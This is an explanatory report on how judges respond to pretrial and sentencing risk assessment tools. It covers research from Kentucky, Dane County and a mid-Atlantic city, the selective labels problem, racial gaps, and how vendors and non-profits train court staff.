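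Judges overrule the recommendation partly because the state set its threshold far from what they were used to. A judge who thought most people with a pending charge should put up some money would not change her mind just because a new law set a different standard, and the law let her reject the recommendation in two words. In the model's terms, she may see almost no cost to herself in jailing a stranger. If the cost of jailing in the table were 5 instead of 20, money bail would have an expected cost of 2.5, and the same recommendation would no longer be enough to change her decision.

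A judge may overrule a recommendation for diversion because there is nowhere to send the offender. Stevenson and Doleac note that some of the Virginia judges who refused to divert low-risk offenders may have wanted to be more lenient but felt that their area lacked alternatives, such as community programmes. *Judging Risk* (2018), Garrett and Monahan's survey of Virginia judges, also raised this shortage. It can't fully explain the refusals, because diversion was also low in many of the state's most populous counties, where one would expect more programmes. But where it does apply, the judge may agree entirely with the tool's forecast and still overrule the recommendation because the county hasn't funded an alternative.

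Court records are a poor guide to judges' reasons. A judge who cites "flight risk" may believe it or may just be giving the quickest reason. Researchers can learn more by watching and interviewing judges. Albright cites ethnographic work by Angèle Christin and by Dasha Pruss, who studied judges' resistance to a sentencing risk tool in Pennsylvania. This work describes a "decoupling" between how a court is supposed to use an algorithm and how people there actually use it. In interviews, Esthappan found a more deliberate, strategic use of scores, in which a judge can emphasize a low score when she wants to release someone and play it down when she doesn't.

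The blame theory would predict this selective use, since protection from blame is useful only for a decision the judge wants to make. Selective use also makes a judge's own explanation hard to interpret. Interviews are good evidence that judges use scores this way, but they can't show how often, because a judge may not know that herself.

#### Who got the benefit

Judges overrode the recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants. Albright estimated the law's effect separately by race in an earlier analysis that the 2025 version of the paper leaves out. Lenient bail rose by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Before the law, low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races had received lenient bail at similar rates. Afterwards, the rates differed by about 10 points, even though these defendants had all received the same recommendation.

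The tool accounts for some of the racial gap in lenient bail across all defendants, because Black defendants had higher scores on average and so qualified for the lenient recommendation less often. If every judge had followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely to get lenient bail. The actual gap was 9.3 points, and the other 6 points came from how judges responded to the recommendation.

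Most of the racial gap arose because judges in places with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation for everyone, not because individual judges followed it for white defendants and overruled it for Black ones. When Albright let the estimated response to the law vary by judge, the racial difference shrank by about three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a handful more than 30% are. Stevenson had found a similar pattern in releases, with the gains concentrated among judges who saw more white defendants.

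Nobody has established why those judges responded less. They may be more experienced, have seen past releases go badly, or face tougher elections in bigger counties. The racial make-up of a county could also affect how punitive its judges are. The reason is little comfort to a Black defendant with a score of 8 who got money bail in Louisville when a white defendant with the same score was released without it in a rural county, but it matters for the remedy. Telling judges to treat the defendants in front of them equally would do little to close the gap, because it lies mostly between courts.

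### When people see only the score

Albright's theory concerns advice, but Green and Chen's experiments suggest that a prediction without advice can change what people want as well as what they believe. They have measured how far a displayed score shifts people's own estimates of risk, and have also examined how participants then decide what to do with the defendant.

According to GovTech, participants who saw the tool's predictions gave more weight to the chance that the defendant would miss court or be arrested again. They didn't seem to realise that their priorities had shifted.

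Risk scores can change how much risk someone will accept without changing how dangerous they think a defendant is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone would normally detain anyone with more than a 40% chance of a new arrest. After looking at a series of risk scores, she starts detaining anyone above 30%. A defendant at 35% now goes to jail, although her estimate of his risk hasn't changed. The screen shows her a number for his risk but none for the job he could lose, so she may start to give more weight to the risk and less to the job.

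The shift also made outcomes more unequal, because Black defendants were more likely to be rated high risk and so to get the harsher decisions. Suppose, in the same example, that 20 in 100 Black defendants and 10 in 100 white defendants have a risk between 30% and 40%. Lowering the threshold sends an extra 20 Black defendants and an extra 10 white defendants to jail, so a participant could widen the gap even while applying the same threshold to everyone.

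Green and Chen worry that a court could change its policy this way without anyone deciding to. A county that buys a risk tool might lower the threshold for detention in practice, a change that a legislature would have to vote on, and the judges would sincerely report that their standards had not changed.

It is uncertain how far these experiments apply to real judges. The online participants have never sat through a bail hearing, hear no defence lawyer, and send nobody to jail. A judge who has made thousands of these decisions probably has firmer habits and may be harder to influence, but she also sees scores all day for years, which may make her easier to influence. Participants also have no voters to fear, so the experiments cannot test the blame theory. In Dane County, the commissioner issued the same number of signature bonds whether or not they saw the report. A general move towards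 caution would have reduced that number, so this is some evidence against a large effect of this kind in a real court, though it comes from only one commissioner.

### Kentucky and Dane County

Kentucky's law seems to have had a far larger effect than the report in Dane County. About 15 more people in 100 got the recommended bail in Kentucky, while the report's influence in Dane County's randomised trial was 5.6 points. Much of the difference arises because fewer decisions in Kentucky already matched the recommendation.

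Dane County's report moved the commissioner's orders 19% of the way from their usual pattern to full agreement with the recommendation. Before Kentucky's law took effect, judges granted lenient bail to 31% of the people for whom the law would recommend it, which was 69 points short of full agreement. The law raised that share by about 15 points, closing 22% of the gap. By this measure, judges in both places gave up roughly a fifth of their disagreements with the advice.

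| | Dane County | Kentucky, low and moderate risk |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the advice without receiving it | 70% | 31% |
| Room to move | 30 points | 69 points |
| Movement | 5.6 points | about 15 points |
| Share of the room | 19% | 22% |

The closeness of the two figures may be partly luck. The Dane County trial compared giving judges both scores and a recommendation with giving them no report, and its advice could be strict or lenient. Kentucky's advice was only ever lenient, and most judges there already had the risk levels. The Kentucky figure also doesn't hold for everyone. Of every 100 people near the line between moderate and high risk, more than 80 were not getting lenient bail, and the recommendation changed that for 4.6 to 6.2 of them. Even so, the arithmetic shows that the change was bigger in Kentucky largely because the legislature asked for a bigger change.

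Any other explanation for the difference is conjecture. A statute may protect a judge from blame better than a county's matrix does, especially a matrix that the commissioner himself suspected had little evidence behind it. A commissioner may also have less to fear from voters than an elected judge, and so need less protection. The Dane County trial could have missed some influence because the commissioner got better at guessing the scores he was not shown, whereas a comparison of Kentucky before and after the law would include anything judges learned over time. To test these ideas, a court system would have to give all its judges the same recommendation and vary only its stated source.

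## Who decides better: the judge, the tool, or the two together?

A judge who overrules a risk tool may know something the tool leaves out or may be making a mistake, and counting how often judges overrule tools cannot show which. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions that are easy to confuse: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and whether judges decide better once they have it. Answering one does not answer the others. A tool could predict better than any judge and still not improve decisions, for instance because judges ignore it in exactly the cases where it is right.

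### The missing outcomes

Researchers can see what released defendants do, but not what jailed defendants would have done. This is the selective labels problem, and it affects every comparison between a judge and a tool.

Suppose a judge sees ten defendants, numbered by the tool's estimate of their risk from 1 (lowest) to 10 (highest). She releases six. A court that followed the tool and also released six would choose defendants 1 to 6.

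| Defendants | Judge's order | Order if the court followed the tool | New arrest after release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Release | Release | No |
| 5 | Release | Release | Yes |
| 7 | Release | Jail | No |
| 8 | Release | Jail | Yes |
| 4, 6 | Jail | Release | Unknown |
| 9, 10 | Jail | Jail | Unknown |

Two of the judge's six releases ended in a new arrest, a rate of 33%. The tool's rate depends on whether police would have arrested defendants 4 and 6, who were in jail, if they had been released. If police would have arrested neither, the tool's rate is one in six, or 17%, which is better than the judge's. If police would have arrested both, its rate is 50%, which is much worse.

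Defendants 4 and 6, if released, might not have behaved like the released people with similar scores. The judge may have jailed defendant 4 because he had threatened a witness, which the tool does not record. He would then be riskier than his score suggests, and assuming he would have behaved like the others would make the tool look better than it is. If she jailed him because she was tired and irritable, that assumption might be about right.

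The range of possible results can be just as wide in real data. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang compared 62 bail judges with a tool, and the missing outcomes alone meant that anywhere from 0% to 98% of the judges could have been worse than the tool.

### Two ways round the problem

One solution is to study courts that assign cases to judges more or less at random. Each judge then sees a similar mix of defendants, so a lenient judge's results show what would have happened if some of the people a strict judge jailed had been released.

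Researchers can use differences between judges to estimate the rearrest rate if a court released everyone the tool rates as low enough risk. For example, suppose a strict judge releases 70% of this group and 16% of those are arrested again, while a lenient judge releases 90% and 20% are arrested again. The rearrest rate rises by 4 points when releases rise by 20 points, so at 100% it should be about 22%. Researchers can compare this estimate with the record of a judge who releases the same share of all defendants as the tool would. If 25% of the people she releases are arrested again, she does 3 points worse than the tool. The weak point is the assumption that the trend continues in a straight line from 90% to 100%.

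The other solution is to randomise whether the judge sees the tool's report, as researchers did in Dane County. Suppose the judge sees the report in 1,000 cases and does not see it in another 1,000. Court records show how many people in each group got a signature bond and were then arrested. They cannot show how many people got cash bail unnecessarily, because nobody knows what those people would have done on a signature bond. But randomisation makes the number of harmless people, meaning those who would not be arrested on a signature bond, about equal in both groups. If 600 harmless people got a signature bond without the report and only 590 with it, then about ten more harmless people must have got cash bail with the report. Researchers can therefore measure how much the report changed each type of error without knowing the total number of errors in either group.

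### The case for the machine

The best-known evidence for the tool comes from New York City. According to *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026), Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a gradient-boosted model on 758,027 pretrial cases to predict missed court dates and new arrests. They concluded that using its predictions could in principle reduce both the jail population and crime. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) summarises the study as finding that racial disparities could fall as well.

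A court could jail fewer people and also have less crime by correcting mistakes in how judges rank defendants by risk. Suppose a judge releases one man with a 60% chance of a new arrest and jails two others with a 20% chance each. Jailing the first man and releasing the other two would free a cell and reduce the expected number of arrests from 0.6 to 0.4. The more often judges rank people wrongly, the more such swaps are possible.

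These gains are simulated, and a court that only showed judges the model's predictions would get just part of the benefit, or none. Still, there is other evidence that judges make avoidable mistakes. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic errors in predicting defendants' behaviour, although most judges may make no such errors.

APPR, which promotes the PSA, states that actuarial tools generally predict outcomes better than professional judgment, and cites research in which experienced professionals relying on judgment alone did no better than chance. Even if that is true of tools in general, a particular county's tool may not predict better than the judges there.

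### Sixty-two judges who already had a tool

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied what judges add to a tool they already have. Their data cover 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city had developed its own tool, which scores defendants from 1 to 6 on their risk of missing court dates and of being arrested again. A 6 for new arrests led to a recommendation to detain, which the tool gave in about 16% of cases. The judges overrode 18% of all recommendations and rejected advice to detain far more often than advice to release.

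The judges' report also contained information the tool did not use, such as a detailed description of the charges, the person's address, and a pretrial officer's notes about mental illness or threats to a victim. A judge could therefore have had good reason to override the tool.

Angelova and colleagues compared judges with the tool at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of her defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores. A judge who overrides the tool only because she is more lenient ranks people in the same order, so her results will match the tool's. Her results can be better or worse only if she chooses different people.

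On average, the judges did worse than the tool. Among the people they released, the rate of missed court dates and new arrests was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the tool, a relative increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The final version of the paper, which Angelova and colleagues published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, reports the same 90/10 split.

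#### What the better judges knew

The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, and for people who looked similar on paper. They had about as much experience and similar politics. The one notable difference in background was that fewer of them had worked in law enforcement.

The better judges differed from the weaker ones in their use of facts outside the formula. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted the judges' decisions from the recorded facts alone. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so the extra information must have been helping them. The weaker judges did worse than the model of theirs, which suggests that they would have improved just by applying their usual standards consistently.

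The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little weight to the aggravating factors in the report. They also required money bail more often. The better judges more often ordered treatment for drug use or counselling for mental health problems. In a survey, they attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and a person's finances, while the weaker judges attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race. The survey answers are the judges' own accounts of how they decide, but they fit the court records.

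The weaker judges also became less likely to release defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release. The drop was about 12 percentage points two work periods later, according to a graph in NBER's summary. The better judges showed no such reaction.

This study is the best evidence that most overrides make decisions worse, at least in one city. Its conclusion depends on assuming that judges are trying only to prevent missed court dates and new arrests. That is reasonable there because the law allows bail judges to consider nothing else, and the results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only violent arrests. However, the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify most of the good ones, so the city could not let the best 10% override the tool and require the rest to follow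 it.

### One commissioner, with and without the tool

In Dane County, the commissioner did better than the tool. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the commissioner alone, the commissioner with the PSA report, and a hypothetical court that always followed the PSA recommendation. They counted two kinds of error: releasing someone on a signature bond who was then arrested again, and imposing cash bail on someone who would not have been arrested again if released on a signature bond.

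Giving the commissioner the report made no significant difference to either error. It changed some of his orders, as the agreement rates show, but did not make them more accurate. There was also no sign that the report helped him pick the right recommendations to overrule.

The PSA never set bail on its own in the trial, so researchers could only calculate a range for how well it would have done. The range was still narrow enough to be useful, because when the commissioner and the PSA disagreed, the commissioner was usually more lenient. Among cases without the report, he gave a signature bond to 195 people for whom the PSA recommended cash bail, and researchers could see from court records what they did next. He required cash bail from only 89 people for whom the PSA recommended a signature bond, and it is unknown how they would have behaved on one.

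Following the PSA alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioner imposed, with no significant difference in the number of signature bonds that ended in a new arrest. The PSA's total error rate for non-white defendants was also significantly higher than the commissioner's. These results come from interim data on about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final findings.

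#### A language model as judge

Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in April 2024. They told it to act as a judge in Dane County, described each defendant using the PSA's inputs, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Like the PSA, Llama 3 would have ordered unnecessary cash bail far more often than the commissioner.

The test gave the model only a short list of facts, while the commissioner also had a police affidavit and legal argument. The test is therefore poor evidence of what a language model could do with a full case file, and even weaker evidence about the models of 2026. *Judging by Appearances?* (2025) describes a newer audit that tested whether vision-language models (which can process images as well as text) could predict the bail decision from a mugshot and a case report. A model could do well on that test by copying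 judges' mistakes, so a high score would not mean that it could predict what defendants will do.

### Why the studies disagree

The mid-Atlantic tool outperformed most judges, while the PSA did worse than a commissioner in Dane County, Wisconsin. Much of this contrast may come from how researchers set up the comparison. Dane County's release matrix recommended cash bail more often than the commissioner imposed it, so following the matrix would also lead to more unnecessary cash bail. In the mid-Atlantic study, Angelova and colleagues avoided this by comparing each judge with the tool at the same release rate.

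The PSA's poor result may therefore reflect where Dane County drew its line more than how well the scores rank people. With a more lenient matrix, the same scores might have matched the commissioner or beaten him. The PSA may also have sorted people poorly in Dane County, as Danser and colleagues suggested. By contrast, the mid-Atlantic city's tool, which officials had built from local cases, predicted misconduct almost as well as a model like Kleinberg's.

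The studies also compared different people. The mid-Atlantic judges all had the tool's report, so that study cannot show how they would have done without it. In the Dane County trial, one commissioner heard most of the cases. If about one judge in ten can beat a good tool, he may be one of them.

#### What each mistake costs

Even with identical data, two people can disagree about who decides better because they disagree about which mistakes are worse. Let c be the harm of one unnecessary cash bail order, measured against the harm of one signature bond that ends in a new arrest. Then:

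total harm = signature bonds followed by a new arrest + c × unnecessary cash bail orders

The example below has 100 defendants. The judge orders cash bail for 25 of them and the tool for 36, about the same rates as in Dane County, but the errors are invented.

| | Judge | Tool | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bonds followed by a new arrest | 20 | 17 | |
| Unnecessary cash bail orders | 17 | 25 | |
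| **Total harm if c = 0.25** | **24.25** | **23.25** | Tool |
| **Total harm if c = 1** | **37** | **42** | Judge |
| **Total harm if c = 2** | **54** | **67** | Judge |

The tool prevents three more arrests than the judge but imposes eight more unnecessary cash bail orders, so the two tie when c is 3/8. People can read the data correctly and still disagree about which is better. Someone who considers a few days in jail minor compared with a burglary will prefer the tool, while someone who thinks about the defendant losing his job will prefer the judge.

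Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the commissioner in the real trial was clearly better than the PSA alone if an unnecessary cash bail order is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond that ends in a new arrest. An earlier version of their paper gives the threshold as 1.63 for missed court dates and only 0.35 for arrests for new violent crimes. The last figure is so low because only about 5% of defendants had such an arrest. If preventing violence is the only aim, nearly all cash bail is unnecessary, and the stricter decision-maker does badly.

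Below these thresholds, the data did not show which of the two was better. The PSA alone was not clearly better at any value of c between 0.01 and 100, so even someone who cared almost entirely about crime would have no firm evidence for preferring it.

#### More releases without more crime

Anwar and colleagues compared judges by how often they followed release recommendations and found that some released far more people than others with no difference in recidivism. The recidivism rates cover everyone assigned to a judge, including people she jailed, so the comparison avoids the selective labels problem if cases reach judges at random, as they did in Pittsburgh.

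Judges who departed from a recommendation often did so because they penalised criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more heavily than the tool did. Anwar and colleagues conclude that if the judges who seldom followed the tool did so more often, more people could go home without any loss of public safety. But a court might get the same benefit without using risk scores, by persuading its strictest judges to be as lenient as their colleagues.

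#### The two together

Courts usually adopt a tool in the hope that a judge who sees its score will decide better than the judge or the tool would alone. Research from other fields gives this limited support. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), a meta-analysis, found that on average people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

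The bail studies are no more encouraging. In the mid-Atlantic city, most judges made the tool's decisions worse, and in Dane County the tool did not change the commissioner's accuracy. The 10% of judges who beat the tool show that the combination can work, but only if the judge can tell useful extra information from noise. These findings don't transfer easily to sentencing, where a study that counts only new crimes would count a judge's mercy towards a young defendant as an error.

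### Accuracy and legitimacy

If the mid-Atlantic city had released the same number of people but chosen them by risk score, about 24 fewer in every 1,000 released would have missed court or been arrested. That would have benefited victims as well as the court. But a judge does more than predict, so this benefit does not settle whether a formula should have the power to jail someone.

A judge can listen to the defendant, who may know something that no database contains, for example that his pending charge is a case of mistaken identity. Even if nothing he says changes the order, many people would think it wrong to jail him without letting him speak to someone with the power to release him.

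A judge can also give reasons and respond to objections. The PSA's points table adds the same number of points for a pending charge however weak the charge is, and a defence lawyer's arguments cannot change that number.

Finally, a judge is accountable for her decisions. A higher court can reverse them, and in many states voters can remove her from office. In a 2025 talk on the research by Ben-Michael and colleagues, Kosuke Imai said this is a reason to leave decisions to humans even when they decide less well, since we may want to hold "someone, rather than something, accountable".

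These are good arguments for a proper hearing, which many defendants never get. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges generally decided from the report before speaking to the defendant or either lawyer. The defendant then appeared by video from the jail, usually for less than five minutes. The judge typically asked him nothing, the prosecutor was almost never there, and the public defender offered only perfunctory information. It is hard to argue that replacing this judge with a formula would deprive the defendant of a chance to be heard.

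Inconsistent judges also treat defendants unfairly. Suppose one of the weaker judges has just heard about a stranger's violent crime, and she jails a low-risk man she would have released the week before. She could not defend that reason in open court and may not be aware of it, and an appeal court would not find it in the transcript. Although a human judge decided his case, he never learns her real reason, and nobody answers for the mistake. Racial gaps like the one that Data Collaborative for Justice found in New York would not show up in a single transcript either, because they are visible only across thousands of cases.

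A formula would at least treat this man the same way in both weeks, but consistency is only part of fairness. A tool that gives too much weight to pending charges makes the same mistake about every defendant who has them, whereas a defendant with a bad judge can hope for a better one next time.

Giving a judge the tool's score does not necessarily combine the strengths of judge and tool. Some judges Esthappan interviewed cited scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. When a judge does this, the defendant loses both the tool's consistency and an honest explanation of why the judge jailed them.

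The case for a human decision is strongest when someone may go to jail. A person whose score leads to a recommendation of detention has a strong claim to a judge who will listen before deciding, even if that judge predicts less accurately than the tool. The claim is much weaker for a shoplifter whom Kentucky sends home without a hearing, because he has less at stake.

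## Who trains judges and court staff on these tools, and what is taught?

Most published courses on risk assessment tools are for the clerks who score them and the officers who write the reports. Clerks need to know the scoring rules, such as whether a dismissed charge counts, and officers need to know what conclusions the results can support. Judges need to know how much a score should change their minds, but training for them is shorter and harder to find, and Garrett and Monahan's survey found almost none in Virginia.

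### Staff who score the tool

APPR publishes a complete course for people who score the PSA, including a script for the trainer. The course takes five to six hours, according to APPR's *High-Fidelity Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment*. Staff learn the legal background, the nine factors and the purpose of the release matrix, and score three fictional defendants on paper.

Clerks have more trouble with definitions than with arithmetic. The tool's researchers defined "violent" differently from both the FBI and state law, so officials have to list the state offences that fit the researchers' definition. A clerk who relied on the criminal code instead could get the violence flag wrong. APPR therefore wants a reviewer to rescore some cases, measure each clerk's accuracy on each factor, and send those who struggle to a coach. It also offers shorter classes, such as *Scoring the PSA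 Correctly* (2025), a free 90-minute online session.

COMPAS courses spend more time on software and managing offenders. San Diego County Probation's *Northpointe Suite Software and COMPAS SB135 Re-Entry Assessment Training* takes four hours and covers the tool's logic and validation, the criminology behind it, interpretation and case planning. It teaches the re-entry version, for people leaving custody, so it has little to do with bail or sentencing. The county's eight-hour *Northpointe Suite Software and COMPAS Basic Refresher Training* adds scoring practice and interview skills. None of the two courses' nine stated objectives mentions errors, bias or disagreeing with a score.

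Professionals can also buy the Global Institute of Forensic Research's *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS) Training*, a six-hour video course listed at $541. The institute advertises that the lead developer of COMPAS presents the course. The course covers the tool's development, the research on it, the coding rules and how to interpret the findings.

### What equivant sells to California's courts

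In 2020, the Judicial Council of California, which makes policy for the state's courts, invited bids for software to run pretrial risk tools. Its *Notice of Intent to Award* (2020) named equivant and two other companies, but equivant markets itself in *California + Northpointe Suite Pretrial = Advancing Justice, Together* as "California's state-approved pretrial solution provider".

The Judicial Council of California's *Standard Amendment Coversheet* (2025) extends the contract to October 2028 and sets new prices. The prices cover pretrial software that can run the PSA, but COMPAS is not listed. "Training (User and Admin)" is priced at $205 an hour.

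| Size of court | Hours from equivant's staff | Listed price |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 32 | $6,560 |
| Medium | 116 | $11,480 |
| Large | 176 | $36,080 |

In a large court, equivant trains local trainers, who then teach everyone else. The medium court's figures contain a mistake, since 116 hours at $205 an hour would cost $23,780. All these figures are estimates, and each court settles its own final hours. Training is a minor part of the work. Moving a small court's old data into the system would cost $43,460, more than six times as much as training its staff.

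No item on the price list covers teaching judges to interpret a score. The only training the state has priced is in how to use and administer the software. For judges, equivant offers a "Judicial Portal", an add-on that costs a small court $15,000 and a large one $40,000. The first benefit listed for it is to "expedite release decisions". The price list doesn't detail what trainers teach, though, and a trainer who shows judges the portal might well explain the scores too.

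### Officers who write the report

The Michigan Department of Corrections wrote its 2017 manual for judges and lawyers as well as its own staff. It tells officers not to use COMPAS results to choose between prison and supervision in the community. Officers use the results to plan supervision, with a grid that rates each need as "unlikely", "probable" or "highly probable". Next to each significant need, an officer who recommends probation writes how to meet it, while one who recommends prison writes that prison staff will assess it.

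The manual includes a sample report on a 19-year-old whom police stopped with a friend and two handguns in the car. He had used marijuana daily since he was 15, but COMPAS rated substance abuse as an unlikely need. The officer who wrote the report recommended probation without drug counselling, because he seemed to have stopped using it, and added random drug tests in case he had not. The example is sensible teaching because it shows an officer checking a rating against the rest of the file.

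The manual also explains when a low score may mislead. The violence scale excludes the current offence, so someone convicted of sexual assault or domestic violence can appear low risk despite severe or repeated abuse. The department recommends a second, specialised tool in such cases.

The manual's account of the evidence is weaker. Most of the validity data come from equivant, including a study of 17,913 people released in Michigan. One table reports internal consistency, which is how closely the questions in a scale go together. The manual gives 0.7 as the usual standard and 0.6 as sometimes acceptable, but does not comment on the three of its 18 scales that fall below 0.6. One of these is history of violence, at 0.59, which the manual calls a key element of the violence risk scale. A scale with a low figure can still be useful for prediction, but a reader would need someone to explain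 why.

The manual presents ProPublica's accusation of racial bias, then two rebuttals, one of them from equivant, but does not explain that both sides' figures can be right. It also quotes the *Loomis* court's approval of COMPAS, subject to the ruling's "limitations and cautions", without listing the cautions.

Michigan's State Appellate Defender Office announced a course for defence lawyers in *SADO Conducts Training on Use of COMPAS at Sentencing*. It covered what the scores mean, how reliable they are, the limits on their use, and the constitutional and state-law objections to raise in court. The subtitle was "What Every Defense Attorney Needs to Know", but judges, prosecutors and probation agents could also attend. A judge who went to the session and read the manual would have heard both sides, as the office has an interest too, because it represents people whom a high score can hurt.

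### Judges who read the score

APPR runs a three-hour session for "stakeholders", the officials and community members involved in adopting the PSA. It is about half as long as the scorers' course and covers pretrial law, how researchers developed the tool, the factors and points, and the release matrix. The audience presumably includes judges, because APPR wants decision-makers to understand the tool's purpose. APPR's *Guide to Stakeholder Education* is for the "project champions", team leads and policy team members who will give the presentation, so judges may learn about the PSA from the colleagues who campaigned for it.

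APPR's *Judicial Officer Pretrial Justice Orientation* is a reading list for new judges. In it, APPR notes that some new judges have little experience of criminal law, and that even former prosecutors may know little of the research on pretrial release. The list links to five research summaries, on money bail, detention, drug testing, location monitoring and pretrial monitoring. None is about risk tools, although APPR has a summary on them, in which it warns that accuracy can vary widely by tool and place.

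Some courses on risk assessment are designed for judges. All Rise's *What Judges Need to Know About Criminogenic Risk, Need, and Responsivity* is an online module on how validated tools can inform a judge's decisions. Other programs tend to cover risk assessment in training for other roles. The Illinois Judicial College's *Comprehensive Education Plan* for probation education is for probation, pretrial and detention staff. Justice Speakers Institute (2026) sells a series on AI in the justice system, with sessions lasting from an hour to half a day. Its outline puts risk assessment in the course on community supervision, while the judges' course covers due process, accountability and AI in court decisions. These examples come from only a few catalogues, and a judicial college may teach risk tools in a class with a more general title.

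Two states tried to do more by law. California Penal Code's *Section 1320.24* (2019) would have required the Judicial Council to train judges and write rules on how they should use risk information, but voters rejected the wider bail law in 2020. In Colorado, a state commission approved guidance in 2018 on choosing, using and teaching pretrial tools. A bill containing parts of that guidance passed the House and two Senate committees but died when the 2019 session ended, according to the Colorado Department of Public Safety.

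### What the courses leave out

The table compares four sets of teaching material by their coverage of subjects a judge would need. "Not listed" means the published outline does not mention the subject, but a trainer might still cover it.

| Subject | San Diego's COMPAS courses | Michigan's manual | APPR's three-hour session | Michigan defenders' course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local error rates | Not listed | Outcomes by risk level, from equivant | Not listed | Reliability of scores |
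| When to depart from the tool | Not listed | Sexual and domestic violence cases | Not listed | Limits on use |
| Who set the thresholds | Not listed | Not explained | Purpose of the local matrix | Not listed |
| The case against the tool | Not listed | ProPublica's claim, with rebuttals | Not listed | Legal objections |

The most serious gap is the lack of local error rates. APPR supplies slides showing results from the 1.25 million cases that researchers used to develop and validate the PSA. In Boone County, far fewer people with a new-crime score of 5 are arrested again than in those cases, so a judge there who had seen only the slides would overestimate their risk.

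Many courts should be able to fill this gap. California's *SB36* (2019) requires pretrial agencies to validate their tools at least every three years, using recent data from their own area or a similar one. APPR recommends local validation every one to three years, and its matrix templates have space for the results.

Courses teach thresholds better, at least to the people who set them. In its *Release Conditions Matrix* training, APPR presents the matrix as a local policy and asks officials to examine how they perceive and measure risk. Judges appointed later may see only the finished matrix. APPR also states that the matrix levels are guidelines and that judges make the final decision, but a judge still has to work out when to depart from the guidelines.

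*Pretrial Risk Assessment Education & CPAT-R Training*, an online course on a Colorado pretrial tool, is meant to explain both what such tools are for and what they "are not intended to do."

### Non-profits can promote a tool too

Arnold Ventures, the PSA's funder, also supports APPR and licenses the companies that may offer the tool in their software. APPR offers much of its training free, so it does not earn fees when a county keeps the PSA, but it still wants counties to use the tool. Its fidelity guide calls it essential that stakeholders "support the newly planned pretrial practices", and APPR offers a video in which two judges explain why their courts adopted the PSA. The same page acknowledges that some people are sceptical.

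The guide also cites research that attributes most failed reforms to poor planning and execution, not to faulty tools. A judge who accepted this might blame poor implementation for the disappointing trial results in Dane County, but Danser and colleagues suggested that the PSA may not have sorted people well there. APPR's advice on local validation would, however, help a county discover such a problem.

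A non-profit that helps produce training material can also change its position on the tools. The Pretrial Justice Institute worked with the Chief Probation Officers of California on the *Effective Pretrial Practices Implementation Toolkit*, which covers risk assessment. *Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments (PRAIs)*, a briefing for court officials (Oneto, 2020), reports that the institute later claimed that all pretrial risk tools are racially biased and would widen disparities in jail. Officers who learned from the toolkit would have had no reason to expect this change.

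### The vendor as teacher

Courts have good reasons to let the company that built a tool teach it. Its staff know what each question means, which version suits which people, and what the tool was not meant to do. In Paul Zilly's case, a co-founder of Northpointe, the company that built COMPAS, told the court that he had not designed it for sentencing. A local trainer who had only read the manual might not have known that, or might have lacked the standing to say it to a judge.

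The vendor equivant earns more when courts keep using its products. At the listed price of $1,500 per user, a California court with 20 users would pay $30,000 a year for the software, while training for a small court is a one-time cost of $6,560. The company's brochure *Northpointe Suite* (2017) calls its tools "the most scientifically advanced risk and needs assessments". It also describes a pretrial scale that calculates a "Recommended Supervision Level". A trainer from the company would have to explain that a court could reasonably choose different cutoffs.

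The contract and the brochure show that equivant has a financial interest, but not that its trainers hide weaknesses or encourage judges to rely on scores. A more ordinary explanation for the thin outlines is that probation departments buy the courses to prepare staff for their jobs, which consist of scoring people and planning supervision. To avoid depending on the company's goodwill, a court can let the vendor teach scoring and software, and ask someone with no stake in the tool to teach judges about its errors and the arguments against it.

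### Teaching a secret formula

The handouts in APPR's *PSA Implementation Guides* include a sheet listing every point the tool can assign. A trainer can use it to show a judge how much of a defendant's score comes from a pending charge, which is useful if she thinks the charge is weak.

Nobody can teach COMPAS this way from published material. Michigan's manual lists the violence scale's inputs, including past violence, age at first conviction, failures on supervision, and problems with education or work, but not their weights. A judge who has studied the manual carefully still cannot tell whether a man's high score comes mainly from an old assault or from being out of work. A trainer with access to the software could change one answer and show how the score moves, but this would help only with the cases the class had time to try.

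California's pilot programme avoided some of this difficulty. The Judicial Council of California's tender, *Pretrial Risk Assessment Application for the Superior Courts of California* (2020), lists expanding the use of tools with public factors and weights as one of the programme's goals. Equivant can therefore sell a California court software for a tool that can be explained openly, while keeping its own tool, COMPAS, closed.

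A secret formula is not a good reason to leave error rates out of training. Even without knowing the formula, an agency can count how many people in each risk band were arrested again, as New York's criminal justice agency did for COMPAS. A trainer could show the percentages for all three bands on one slide.

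## What can training fix, and what can it not?

Training gives people knowledge and practice, so it can correct a failure only where more of either would have changed what the clerk or judge did. It can easily help a clerk who misreads a definition, but it cannot help a judge who understands a score perfectly and has no treatment programme to send the defendant to. Trusting a score too much falls between these cases. Tests of training for it have mostly had disappointing results so far, although it seems like a problem a course should fix.

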